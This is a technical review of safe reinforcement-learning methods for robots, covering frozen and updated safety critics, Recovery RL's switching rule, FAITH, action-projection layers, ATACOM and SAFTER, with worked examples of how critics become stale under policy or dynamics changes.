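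The assumption about small risks is needed because the critic estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the pre-trained policy. A fine-tuned policy might instead take one slightly risky action after another. Suppose an action has a 12% chance of causing an immediate failure, and the pre-trained policy would never fail afterwards. With the default settings, the critic scores the action at 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, which is below the threshold, so the action is allowed. If the fine-tuned policy takes such an action at every step, its discounted risk R satisfies R = 0.7(0.12 + 0.88R), which gives 0.22, more than twice the threshold. Its chance of failing within ten steps is 72%.

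This example satisfies the assumption as written, since 12% is above the threshold of 10%. The discount creates the gap, and raising the minimum probability to τ/g, or about 14%, would close it. The fixed critic is stale here only because the policy changed. Re-estimating it for the new policy would also solve the problem, because the action would then score 0.22 and the mask would remove it. A corollary in the appendix assumes a critic that matches each successive policy, but the printed algorithm never computes one.

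### How far a dynamics shift can move the risk

Suppose now that the policy stays fixed and the critic was perfect under the old dynamics P. The new dynamics P̂ differ from P by at most e in total variation. That is, for any state, action and set of next states, the probability of landing in that set changes by at most e. Let Q and Q̂ be the policy's risks under the old and new dynamics, V and V̂ their averages over the policy's actions in a state, and D the largest difference between Q and Q̂ anywhere. In any state that is not already a failure,

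$$Q-\hat Q \;=\; g\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[V-\hat V\big]\;+\;g\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\hat V\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\hat V\big]\Big)$$

The part with V − V̂ is at most gD, since the average of a difference cannot exceed the largest difference. The remaining part compares two averages of the same quantity V̂, which lies between 0 and 1. Moving a share e of the probability changes such an average by at most e, so this part is at most ge. Together they give D ≤ gD + ge, and therefore

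$$D\;\le\;\frac{g\,e}{1-g}$$

With g = 0.95 and e = 0.01, the bound is 0.19. An action that the critic correctly scored at 0.05 before the shift could have a risk of 0.24 after it, above many thresholds. Lowering a threshold of 0.1, even to zero, could not compensate for an error that large.

With SQRL's default discount of 0.7, the same 1% shift moves the risk by at most 0.023, so lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.077 would compensate for it. That discount also keeps the critic from flagging falls more than six steps away. A critic with a longer horizon gives earlier warnings, but small errors in the dynamics accumulate over more steps.

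Reinforcement-learning theorists call bounds of this kind simulation lemmas. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual form overstates the error, because it counts newly misplaced probability at every step without allowing for what earlier steps have already misplaced. Their tight version, rescaled from rewards to risk, is

$$D\;\le\;\frac{g\,e}{1-g(1-e)}$$

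This gives 0.16 in the example instead of 0.19. A robot that never fell under the old dynamics and now has a 1% chance of falling at every step reaches this value exactly, so only more information about the shift could justify a smaller bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about learned simulators, where improvement has to come from a better training objective rather than tighter analysis.

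Both formulas describe the worst case, in which all the displaced probability moves from complete safety to failure. If a shift only moves probability between equally safe states, the risk doesn't change. The formulas are also of little use for a nearly deterministic robot. If a foot always lands at one point, and after the shift always lands a millimetre away, the two distributions don't overlap and e is 1, even if the millimetre is harmless. The bound shows that small errors can add up to a large one, but it can't be used to predict the error for a particular machine.

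### Reused critics in 2025 and 2026

Newer designs avoid some of SQRL's dependence on the pre-trained policy. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) pre-trains a safety policy together with critics that predict whether the safety policy can still rescue the system. It then freezes both while a new task policy learns to reach goals. Because the critics' predictions are about the frozen safety policy, changes in the task policy do not make them out of date.

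The tests used a cart balancing a pole and a simulated drone. The worst run had 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps with the cart and 7 in a million steps with the drone, and some runs had none. For the cart, the result depended strongly on the pre-training. It made no mistakes in three runs with one safety policy, but more than 25 in the worst run with another. Every mistake with the cart came after the safety policy had taken over, so the switch had happened too late. Just before a typical failure, the separately initialised critics gave widely different estimates, which suggests that they had little training data for those states and that the coverage assumption had failed. With the filter, the cart reached about 70% of its goals, against 98% for a learner without one.

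Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, instead kept the forecast up to date by using a world model as the critic. This network predicts the next states and whether they violate the constraint. Before each action, it simulates the next few steps with the *current* task policy choosing the actions. Its weights stay fixed during fine-tuning, but its forecast changes whenever the policy does. A recovery policy takes over when the predicted risk is too high. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the recovery policy because real failures provide too little data, and they observed safer exploration as a result.

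On a real robot arm, this filter reduced failures during fine-tuning by an average of 73.1% across three tasks, compared with the same learning algorithm without it. In simulation, Li and colleagues also replaced the world model with a Q-function critic much like SQRL's. Failures rose in all four tasks. In a football task they rose from 879 episodes to 1,687, but in a task with an obstacle the rise, from 1,915 to 2,175, was well within the variation between runs. The two critics differ in both how far ahead they forecast and whose actions they forecast, so the comparison doesn't show why failures rose.

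Both groups pre-trained their filters on the same kind of system they used for fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also added noise to the pre-trained policy to collect failures similar to those likely to occur later. These results support freezing a critic when its data cover the new behaviour, but the experiments did not test a frozen critic under the kind of dynamics shift the bound describes.

A frozen safety model helps at first but limits later performance when the hazards are arranged differently. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict how many steps separate a state from the nearest violation, and gave its output to the policy as an extra input instead of using it to block actions. When they moved the network from a button-pressing task to a navigation task and kept it frozen, it helped a new policy learn faster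 and meet the constraint sooner than a standard constrained algorithm. A network trained from scratch on the navigation task eventually did better than the frozen one, which they attribute to the different distribution of hazards. Fine-tuning the transferred network gave about the same final performance as training from scratch and met the constraint sooner.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) goes further and alternates between updating the safety critic and the policy throughout training. MESA, a method for robots whose joints fail, updates its critic in response to new dynamics. But a pre-trained critic is not always a good starting point for further learning. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) pre-trained a critic on 64 tasks to estimate task success, not safety, and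 then tried it on new scenes and objects. It began well ahead of a critic trained from scratch, lost its lead after one round of training, and then fell behind. One possible explanation is a loss of plasticity, meaning the network had become less able to learn from new data.

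## Recovery RL: one policy for the task and another for getting back to safety

SQRL has no fallback when every action the task policy proposes is dangerous. Thananjeyan and colleagues addressed this with Recovery RL, which adds a second policy to steer the robot away from danger. This recovery policy learns only to reduce the risk of a violation, while the task policy learns only from the task reward. At each step, a safety critic's estimate determines which policy controls the robot.

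### Learning about violations before the task begins

Training starts from recorded transitions that include violations but need not show anyone completing the task. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed a simulated agent at random points and drove it into the nearest obstacle. In another task, a gripper must lift a red block from among other blocks without toppling any of them. They steered the gripper towards the red block and added noise to the controls once it was close, so it sometimes knocked a block over. Of the 20,000 transitions they recorded for this task, 363 contained a violation. Collecting data this way still causes violations, but an engineer can choose where they happen and supervise them.

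These recordings train both a critic, using the same Bellman equation as SQRL, and the recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of this policy. The model-free version is a network that outputs one action for each state and is trained to lower the critic's risk estimate for that action. The model-based version learns to predict the next state. At every step it simulates hundreds of action sequences, finds the one with the lowest total risk over the next 5 to 15 steps, and executes its first action.

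### The switching rule

With a risk threshold τ, the robot executes

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\tau\\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where the task policy proposes a^task and the recovery policy supplies a^rec. Control returns to the task policy as soon as one of its proposals passes the check.

For the block task, the model-free version used a risk discount of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25, so a violation that is sure to happen triggers the recovery policy only when it is at most four steps away. A higher discount would give an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising it too far spread high risk estimates over so much of the space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

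After pre-training, the task policy, the recovery policy and the critic keep learning from the robot's experience, which is split into two data stores. The safety store records the action the robot executed and whether a violation followed. The task store records the reward and the action the task policy proposed, even when the robot executed a different one.

### Crediting the task policy with its proposal

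Relabelling means recording the proposed action in the task store in place of the executed one. Without it, the task policy may never learn that the filter blocks a proposal.

Suppose a robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches its goal, and an obstacle lies straight ahead. The task policy estimates a total reward of −5 for going straight on and −12 for going around, so it proposes going straight on. The filter rejects this, and the recovery policy moves the robot back one step. The way around takes 13 steps from there, so the total is −1 − 13 = −14. If the algorithm stores the executed action, it learns that moving back is worth −14. The estimate for going straight on stays at −5, so the task policy proposes it again on the next visit and the recovery policy moves the robot back again. If the algorithm stores the proposed action instead, the estimate for going straight on falls towards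 −14. Once it drops below −12, the task policy starts to go around.

Recovery RL rarely succeeded in the block task without relabelling. The robot could stay safe indefinitely by retreating from the same blocked action, but it would earn no reward.

Relabelling treats the filter as part of the environment, which therefore changes whenever the critic or the recovery policy learns. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that standard results about policy learning apply only if the filter stays fixed after pre-training. Old entries in the task store can also become misleading, because they record what happened to a proposal under an earlier version of the filter.

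The task policy also comes to depend on the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes an earlier form of this way of assigning rewards and explains that the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe proposals if they earn the reward of the safe actions that replaced them. For example, if the recovery policy steered around the obstacle, proposing to drive straight at it would become a good way to reach the goal. The filter therefore has to stay in place after training.

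A benchmark by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) supports storing the proposed action. They trained five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds each, to stabilise a simulated quadrotor behind a filter that replaced unsafe actions. Storing the executed action lowered the reward, most clearly with PPO, which assumes that its training data come from the current policy. Storing the proposed action and subtracting a penalty for each intervention gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, but it puts a safety term back into the task policy's objective.

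But relabelling is not always necessary. Li and colleagues trained their task policy on the recovery actions themselves, and in *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) stored the executed actions while a real robot learned to insert a USB connector. Both systems learned their tasks, probably because both used demonstrations of the task, so the policy already had examples of useful actions that the filter would allow. Li and colleagues also prove that learning from recovery actions can speed up improvement, but they assume that safe actions lead to higher returns on average than risky ones.

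### Tests in simulation and on a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulated domains, with ten random seeds for each method. In two, an agent that observes its own position crosses an open space with obstacles. Two others are mazes, one of which the agent sees only through images. The last two are the block task and a harder version in which another robot arm moves in and out of the workspace. In all six domains, a violation ends the episode.

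The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Guided by an overhead camera, the robot had to move its instrument tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Each method had three training runs.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL in simulation with five existing safe-learning methods and a policy that ignored the constraint. All the methods learned the task with SAC. One of the five subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The other four, including SQRL, used a critic pre-trained on the same recordings as Recovery RL's, but included its estimates in the task policy's objective. Since these four and Recovery RL all had a pre-trained critic, comparing them tests how best to use one.

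The score was the ratio of successes to violations, accumulated over training, with 1 added to each count to avoid dividing by zero:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{successes}+1}{\text{violations}+1}$$

Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as high on the robot. In the two block tasks, only the version with model-based recovery clearly beat the baselines. On the robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL only with the unconstrained policy and a method that adds the critic's risk estimate to the policy's objective with an adjustable weight. They did not test SQRL there, so the factor of 3 is not evidence of how SQRL would have performed.

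These factors are difficult to interpret because each violation changes the score a lot when violations are rare. A method's first violation halves its score. Ten successes with no violations give a score of 11, and so do 109 successes with nine violations, although many engineers would strongly prefer one outcome to the other. Averaging over runs makes the problem worse. Suppose two runs each have 500 successes, one with no violations and the other with nine. Their scores are 501 and about 50, which average 276, but pooling the counts gives a score of 100.

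Separate counts of successes and safety violations are more informative. In simulation, Recovery RL was among the safest methods in every domain, and it had more successes than the next best method, or a similar number, in every domain except the one with the moving arm. Its advantage is therefore not an artefact of the ratio, although the exact size of that advantage may partly be one.

Shithil and Liu report successes and violations separately. In their USB task, a recovery system that used only a risk estimate reached a final success rate of 68% and averaged 35 unsafe events per three-hour training session. Their own system, which also intervenes when the critic is uncertain, reached 83% and averaged 15 unsafe events.

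### Freezing the safety components

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on the block task with parts removed one at a time. Without pre-training, the critic and the recovery policy had to learn about danger while the robot practised, and performance fell sharply. Performance fell much less when they kept the pre-training but stopped all later updates to both components. Most of the useful knowledge about safety had therefore come from the recordings, and a frozen filter remained effective while the task policy changed.

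The conditions favoured the frozen filter. Pre-training and the task used the same blocks, gripper and dynamics, and the recordings showed the gripper approaching the red block that the task policy had to lift. The critic therefore had data from the region where it would later evaluate proposed actions. The experiment did not test whether a frozen filter would still work with heavier blocks or a weaker gripper.

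Recovery RL still performed well in the block task with 1,000 recorded transitions instead of 20,000, and its performance dropped significantly only with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller set contained the same proportion of violations as the full set, it had only about 18.

### When the recovery policy takes over but fails

A violation can happen because the critic fails to detect the danger or because the recovery policy cannot avoid it. To distinguish these causes, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control when each violation occurred. The table leaves out the two open-space navigation tasks, where Recovery RL almost never violated the constraint.

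| Domain | Recorded transitions | Of which violations | Recovery already active: model-free | Recovery already active: model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, images only | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Block task | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Block task, moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | not tested |

In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was usually already active before a violation occurred, so better detection alone would not have been enough to prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor instead where a good recovery policy is hard to learn.

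However, the percentages do not cleanly separate the two causes, because a violation counts as a failure of the recovery policy even when the critic detects the danger too late for any controller to prevent it. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never active when a violation occurred. Those were failures of detection, and a human waiting for the critic's warning would not have prevented any of them.

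How well a recovery policy works may depend on whether it was trained on examples of successful recovery. Recovery RL's recordings show how to get into danger, and the recovery policy has to infer from the critic how to get back to safety. Li and colleagues instead trained their recovery policy on 120 demonstrations of recovery from near-failures in each simulated task. When they replaced it with a planner that searched for safe actions using their world model, average failures rose in all four tasks. In the football task, the number of episodes with a failure rose from 879 to 2,023. Planning had worked better than a recovery network in Thananjeyan and colleagues' block tasks, but that network was trained without recovery demonstrations.

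Shithil and Liu also trained their recovery policy on human demonstrations, then kept it fixed. They argue that a physical robot should not learn recovery by trial and error, because it would have to experiment in the states where a mistake does damage.

### How a critic becomes stale when only the policy changes

Recovery RL's critic, like the one in Srinivasan and colleagues' proof, estimates risk under a particular policy, here the current combination of task policy and recovery policy. Fine-tuning can therefore make its risk estimates out of date even if nothing else changes.

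The car is again travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall. Before fine-tuning, the task policy brakes in good time at 5 m/s² and needs 10 m to stop. The recovery policy is less skilled and achieves only 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 m. A critic trained on this system estimates almost no risk when the car is 11 m from the wall, because the task policy reliably stops it. Fine-tuning for speed then removes the task policy's braking behaviour. The frozen critic still estimates almost no risk until the car is 10 m away, so the recovery policy takes over too late and the car hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The critic's estimate became wrong even though the brakes and the road did not change, because it depended on braking behaviour stored in the task policy's weights.

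The critic can also be too strict if it learned its estimates from a riskier policy than the current one.

Thananjeyan and colleagues limit this problem by continuing to train the critic on what the combined system does. But the critic can learn about a new behavior only after the task policy has acquired it, and a violation is the clearest evidence that a risk estimate was too low. Li and colleagues' world model avoids this delay by simulating the current task policy before each action.

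Another solution is to define risk independently of the task policy. The critic can estimate what would happen if the robot behaved as safely as possible from the next step onwards, rather than if it kept following its current policy. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts the two definitions. Assuming the safest possible behaviour gives the largest safe set, but a policy trained only to behave that way would ignore the task, so the paper uses the safety value of its actual policy instead. A system with a separate filter can use the safest-behaviour definition for the filter while another policy pursues the reward.

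### FAITH: a critic that assumes the safest available behaviour

A current example of this approach comes from Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, who developed it for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot has to keep every part of its body out of protected regions, such as the space where a person is standing. A harm function h(s) is positive if any part of the robot is inside a protected region, and increases with depth. The ideal critic satisfies

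$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\Big\}$$

where s′ is the state that follows action a. Q* is the worst harm that will occur if the robot takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. An action is acceptable if this value is zero or less.

For the car, h could be its distance past the wall in metres, which is negative while the car is in front of the wall. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the wall, braking fully at 5 m/s² gives Q* = −5, because the car can stop with 5 m to spare. That value is the same whether the task policy drives cautiously or recklessly, because Q* takes the minimum over a′, whereas Recovery RL's equation averages over the actions that the current system would take. The dynamics still determine s′, so weaker brakes would make this critic out of date too.

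A humanoid has far too many possible actions to search for the one with the lowest predicted harm, so Zhang and colleagues train a second network, the backup actor, to output that action. They then use its action in the critic's training target. If the backup actor misses the safest action, the critic tends to overestimate harm and the filter becomes too strict. The backup actor may also choose an action whose harm the critic underestimates, and this error then enters the training target and can make the filter too permissive. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk for the humanoid by penalising backup actions that differ from those in the recorded data.

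The filter is another network, which adds a correction to the proposed action. It does not switch to the backup actor. In training, it minimises

$$\lVert a-a_{\text{task}}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\max\{0,\ Q(s,a)+\delta\}$$

where a is the corrected action, a_task is the proposal, Q is the learned approximation to Q* and δ is a safety margin. The left-hand term keeps the correction small, and the other penalises unacceptable actions, with a weight λ that grows during training.

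This formula also covers situations in which no action is acceptable, for example after someone has pushed the robot hard towards a person. The penalty is then positive for every action, so the filter minimises the squared correction plus λQ. Let a_λ be the action that achieves this minimum and a_Q the one with the lowest predicted harm. Since a_λ scores at least as well as a_Q,

$$\lambda\big(Q(s,a_\lambda)-Q(s,a_Q)\big)\ \le\ \lVert a_Q-a_{\text{task}}\rVert^2$$

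The right-hand side cannot exceed the square of the largest distance between two actions. Dividing both sides by λ shows that a large λ brings the predicted harm close to the lowest achievable value. A trained network only approximates this minimum.

The task policy learns with PPO from the task reward alone, with no penalty for violations or interventions. As in Recovery RL, its updates use the action it proposed rather than the one executed. PPO discards its data after each update, but the critic, the backup actor and the filter learn from a large store that retains old violations and near-violations, so they still have examples of danger after the task policy stops visiting dangerous states. The backup actor also controls the robot for part of some training episodes, which provides data on the behaviour the critic assumes. The task policy's updates exclude those episodes.

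The largest tests used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. In one task it walked at a commanded speed near protected regions, and in the other it was also pushed at the start of each episode. The table compares FAITH against using no filter and against a control barrier function built on a simplified model of the robot, at two of the four settings tested.

| Method | Walking: episodes without a violation | Walking: return | Pushed: episodes without a violation | Pushed: return |
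|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier filter, strictest setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier filter, looser setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking task, FAITH matched the safety of the strictest barrier filter and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. Its safety advantage over the looser barrier filter is small, about 2 violations against 12 in 4,096 episodes. After a push, FAITH was slightly safer than the strictest barrier filter but earned much less reward, because it sometimes let the robot fall away from the protected region instead of trying to stay upright. Falls do not count as violations in these tests because the constraint protects people, not the robot. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated both behaviours on a physical G1 but did not measure how often the behaviours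 succeeded.

These figures are for finished controllers, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues counted violations during training. FAITH's safety components keep learning alongside the task policy, and they need unsafe experience to learn from. Gathering that experience is acceptable in a simulator but could cause damage on a real robot.

Smaller experiments show how much the result depends on the training data and settings. In one, a point mass could only accelerate or brake, and it was rewarded for moving towards positions outside its permitted range. FAITH kept it inside in every episode that began in the safe set. Without the backup actor's episodes in the store, that share averaged 84% and varied widely between runs. When Zhang and colleagues cut the maximum λ to a quarter, almost every episode contained a violation, because the filter then gave too little weight to predicted harm.

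They also trained a FAITH filter, froze it and trained a new task policy behind it. The point mass stayed safe in 99.98% of episodes. In a benchmark with a simulated car, the new policy had no violations. Its average return was 18.5, against 19.2 when the filter and the policy had learned together, a difference within the variation between runs. The filter therefore did not depend on the task policy it had trained with. However, the new policies learned the same tasks under the same dynamics, so they probably proposed actions in states that the critic's training had already covered.

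## Action projection: correcting each action to the nearest one judged safe

FAITH uses a trained network to find a small correction for each unsafe action. If the safety condition is linear in the action, a short formula gives the smallest correction exactly. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues built a safety filter around this formula in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018). They attached the filter to the task policy's network as a final layer, but they trained it beforehand on separate data, and the reward never changes the filter's weights.

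### A linear model and a closed-form correction

Each constraint sets an upper limit C on a measured quantity c, such as the temperature in a data centre or how close a robot is to a wall. The filter predicts the quantity's next value with a model that is linear in the action a:

$$c_{\text{next}}\approx c+g(s)^{\top}a$$

The slope g(s) has one number for each action component, the change in c per unit of that component. A neural network with only ten hidden units computes g(s) from the state. Dalal and colleagues trained this network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, before the task policy started learning.

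The filter then looks for the action closest to the task policy's proposal that keeps the prediction within the limit:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-a_{\text{task}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+g^{\top}a\le C$$

If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest acceptable action lies exactly on the limit, since from any point further inside one could still move nearer to the proposal. The actions on the limit form a line (or a plane, with more components) at right angles to g, so the shortest way back runs along g. The answer therefore has the form a_task − λg. Substituting this into c + gᵀa = C and solving for λ gives

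$$a^{*}=a_{\text{task}}-\lambda g,\qquad \lambda=\max\Big\{0,\ \frac{c+g^{\top}a_{\text{task}}-C}{g^{\top}g}\Big\}$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal would exceed the limit.

Suppose a ball rolls on a table towards a slanting wall, and the policy sets its velocity every half second. Let c be the distance the ball has moved towards the wall. It is now 0.45 m and must not exceed 0.90 m. The direction straight at the wall is (0.6, 0.8), so half a second of motion gives g = (0.3, 0.4). The policy proposes a velocity of (1, 1) m/s, which would take the ball to 0.45 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.15 m, 0.25 m past the limit. Since gᵀg is also 0.25, λ = 1 and the corrected velocity is (1, 1) − λg = (0.7, 0.6) m/s, which takes the ball exactly to 0.90 m. Its speed along the wall stays at 0.2 m/s because the correction removes only motion towards the wall.

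With several constraints, Dalal and colleagues compute λ for each and apply only the largest correction. This is exact if at most one constraint is active at a time. In a corner, a correction away from one wall could push the ball into another, although they didn't see this in their tests. They suggest combining the constraints for two walls into one on the distance to the nearer wall.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In two, the policy set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a target inside a bounded region, and in the other two it controlled the thrust of a spaceship between walls. The task policy started from random weights and changed completely during training, while the layer stayed frozen. No run with the layer violated a constraint. Without it, violations were common, even when the reward included a penalty for approaching the walls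 and the researchers picked the best of six penalty distances for each task. In the spaceship tasks, only the runs with the layer learned to reach the target. The other runs kept crashing, which ended the episode before the ship could earn any reward.

### Short warnings and wrong slopes

Checking one step ahead works for systems that can change course quickly, but it can fail for systems that can't, such as the earlier car that brakes at 5 m/s². If the filter checks only whether the car will hit the wall in the next tenth of a second, it allows the car to accelerate at 10 m/s and 5 m from the wall, because the car will still be about 4 m away at the next check. But the car needs 10 m to stop, so the crash is already unavoidable. The filter first intervenes when the car is about 1 m from the wall, where full braking would shorten the distance traveled in the next tenth of a second by 2.5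 cm.

Dalal and colleagues deal with inertia by setting the limit a little inside the real boundary. They left a margin of 0.1 in the ball tasks, where the region is 1 unit wide, and 0.05 in the spaceship corridor, which is the same width. The right margin depends on speed, since a car going twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop. A fixed margin is therefore large enough only up to a certain speed, and fine-tuning the task policy to go faster could make it too small even if the dynamics stay the same.

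The margin also has to cover changes in c that the action doesn't cause, because the model leaves them out. If the action is zero, the formula predicts no change in c, but a spaceship with its engines off keeps drifting.

The correction also depends on the filter using the right slope. The table repeats the ball example with different filter slopes, while the true slope stays at (0.3, 0.4).

| Slope in the filter | Predicted position | Velocity after correction | Actual position (limit 0.90 m) |
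|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (0.3, 0.4) | 1.15 m | (0.70, 0.60) | 0.90 m |
| Wrong direction: (0.5, 0) | 0.95 m | (0.90, 1.00) | 1.12 m |
| Half the true slope: (0.15, 0.2) | 0.80 m | (1.00, 1.00) | 1.15 m |
| Twice the true slope: (0.6, 0.8) | 1.85 m | (0.43, 0.24) | 0.68 m |

If the learned slope has the wrong direction, the filter detects a problem but mostly corrects the wrong component of the action. If the learned slope is half the true one, as it would be if someone fitted a motor twice as strong and kept the old filter, the filter doesn't intervene at all. A learned slope twice the true one makes the filter overcautious here, but if the ball were already past the limit and had to move back, the same error would make it retreat half as fast as necessary. If the learned slope points more than 90° away from the true one, every correction moves the ball closer to the wall.

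A low prediction error does not guarantee a good slope. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model predicted the next value more accurately, but the safety layer performed worse. One possible reason, at least in the spaceship task, is that constant thrust builds up speed in the direction of that thrust. The model can then attribute movement caused by earlier actions to the current one. Its predictions would fit the recordings, but it would overestimate how much a different action would change the next position.

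### Fine-tuning Octo behind a fixed layer

Engineers who know a robot's equations of motion can calculate the slopes instead of learning them. ATACOM, the layer that kept the robot model Octo within its limits during the air-hockey fine-tuning, works this way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) sets out its theory.

ATACOM tracks the room left before each limit, μ, and lets μ shrink only at a rate that falls to zero as μ does. Suppose the robot moves its mallet straight towards the edge of the table. The layer multiplies the commanded speed by α/√(1+α²), where α = e^{βμ} − 1 and β sets how sharply the slowdown begins. With β = 2, the value in the Octo study, and μ in metres, a command of 1 m/s becomes 0.86 m/s at 50 cm from the limit, 0.22 m/s at 10 cm and 0.02 m/s at 1 cm. Strictly speaking, this is not a projection, because the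 layer also slows commands that were already safe. In general the command sent to the robot is

$$a_{\text{safe}}=a_{\text{drift}}(s)+a_{\text{err}}(s)+B(s)\,a_{\text{task}}$$

The matrix B(s) does the rescaling. The drift term cancels motion that would carry the robot towards a limit even without a command. Dalal and colleagues' model leaves out this drift. The error term brings the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it over a limit.

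The layer needs the robot's current state, a model in which the state's rate of change is linear in the command, and a differentiable formula for every constraint. The air-hockey arm has 14 constraints: seven keep the joints within their range, five keep the mallet on the table surface and inside its edges, and two keep the wrist and elbow above a minimum height. Octo issues a velocity for the mallet 12.5 times a second. The layer runs 50 times a second, so it can adjust each command several times as the arm moves.

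Unfiltered Octo broke the limits even though the expert's recordings showed only safe play. Tölle and colleagues reported that filtered Octo's scoring improved steadily during fine-tuning. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, the fuller account of the work, shows a similar improvement for unfiltered Octo, measured over 500 simulated episodes per checkpoint. The filter therefore made Octo safer without noticeably changing how often it scored.

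On the real table, the researchers ran only the filtered version, because they judged that unfiltered Octo might hit the table hard. They describe its performance as reasonable but give no success rate. They also tested the layer on a real arm controlled by the model π0, which had to pick up objects and put them in a box. Without the layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With it, every run was safe, and the average time to finish rose only from 23 to 25 seconds. However, the researchers drew the boxes around the obstacles by hand for each run, so the test gives little evidence of how well a filter would work if it had to find obstacles itself.

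Octo learned by imitation, but Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of layer on a real air-hockey robot while fine-tuning its policy for reward. The policy scored in 87% of simulated attempts but only 12% of real ones, because the real arm and puck moved differently from the simulated ones. They then fine-tuned it on the real table for 3,000 episodes, about 24 hours, with ATACOM in place. Success fell at first and then rose to 71%, while the largest violation in the evaluations stayed close to zero. The experiment had no unfiltered run for comparison, but it shows a frozen filter working on hardware while reward-based training changes the policy.

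Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of errors in the filter's model. In simulation, they set the arm's maximum speed in the model to between 50% and 150% of the true value and trained a policy with each setting. With the correct value, 0.1% of episodes contained a violation, mainly because the filter ran at only 50 Hz and the arm did not follow commands perfectly. Overestimating the speed generally caused more violations, because the filter relied on corrections faster than the arm could make. Underestimating it was usually safer, but the robot hit the puck more slowly. If wear lowers a motor's top speed, a correct model becomes an overestimate, which is the more dangerous error.

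Their theory bounds the constraint violation caused by small model errors. If the model's error in the state's rate of change never exceeds ω and the constraint changes by at most J per unit of state, the violation settles at no more than about Jω/λ, where λ is now the strength of the error term. With an error of 5 cm/s, J = 1 and λ = 10 per second, that is 5 mm. The bound holds only if the robot can carry out the correction, which it can't do in the overestimated-speed test.

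Wrong information about the surroundings can matter just as much. In another simulation, a robot had to reach a target among ten slowly circling obstacles. It succeeded in every episode when the filter used the obstacles' exact velocities, but in 55% of episodes when the filter treated the obstacles as stationary at each step.

### SAFTER: checking that the robot can still stop

ATACOM, like Dalal and colleagues' layer, checks only the immediate effect of an action. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that a robot can get trapped between several moving objects. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) instead requires that the robot can still stop safely after each action.

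The robot is a four-legged Unitree Go2 that must cross a space with obstacles. The task policy sets its forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second, and a separate frozen controller moves the legs. A laser scanner (LiDAR) measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 120 rays.

The fallback is a prescribed stopping manoeuvre in which all three speeds decay exponentially at a rate of 8 per second. From its top forward speed of 2 m/s, the robot would travel another 2/8 = 0.25 m before stopping. The filter simulates four seconds of this manoeuvre and checks the clearance from all 120 measured points at 20 moments, which gives 2,400 conditions. It also checks the current motion, the speed limits and the final position, where it requires an extra 60 cm of clearance.

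Correcting an action for thousands of conditions separately would take a large optimisation. SAFTER combines their margins into one number with a soft minimum:

$$\text{softmin}(m_1,\dots,m_N)=-\frac1\kappa\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-\kappa m_i}$$

This number is never larger than the smallest margin, so if it is positive, every condition holds. With κ = 50, margins of 0.10 and 0.12 combine to 0.094. Unlike an ordinary minimum, the result changes smoothly when a different obstacle becomes the closest. It can be lower than the smallest margin by up to log(N)/κ, which is 0.16 for the roughly 2,760 clearance conditions here, so the filter is somewhat stricter than necessary.

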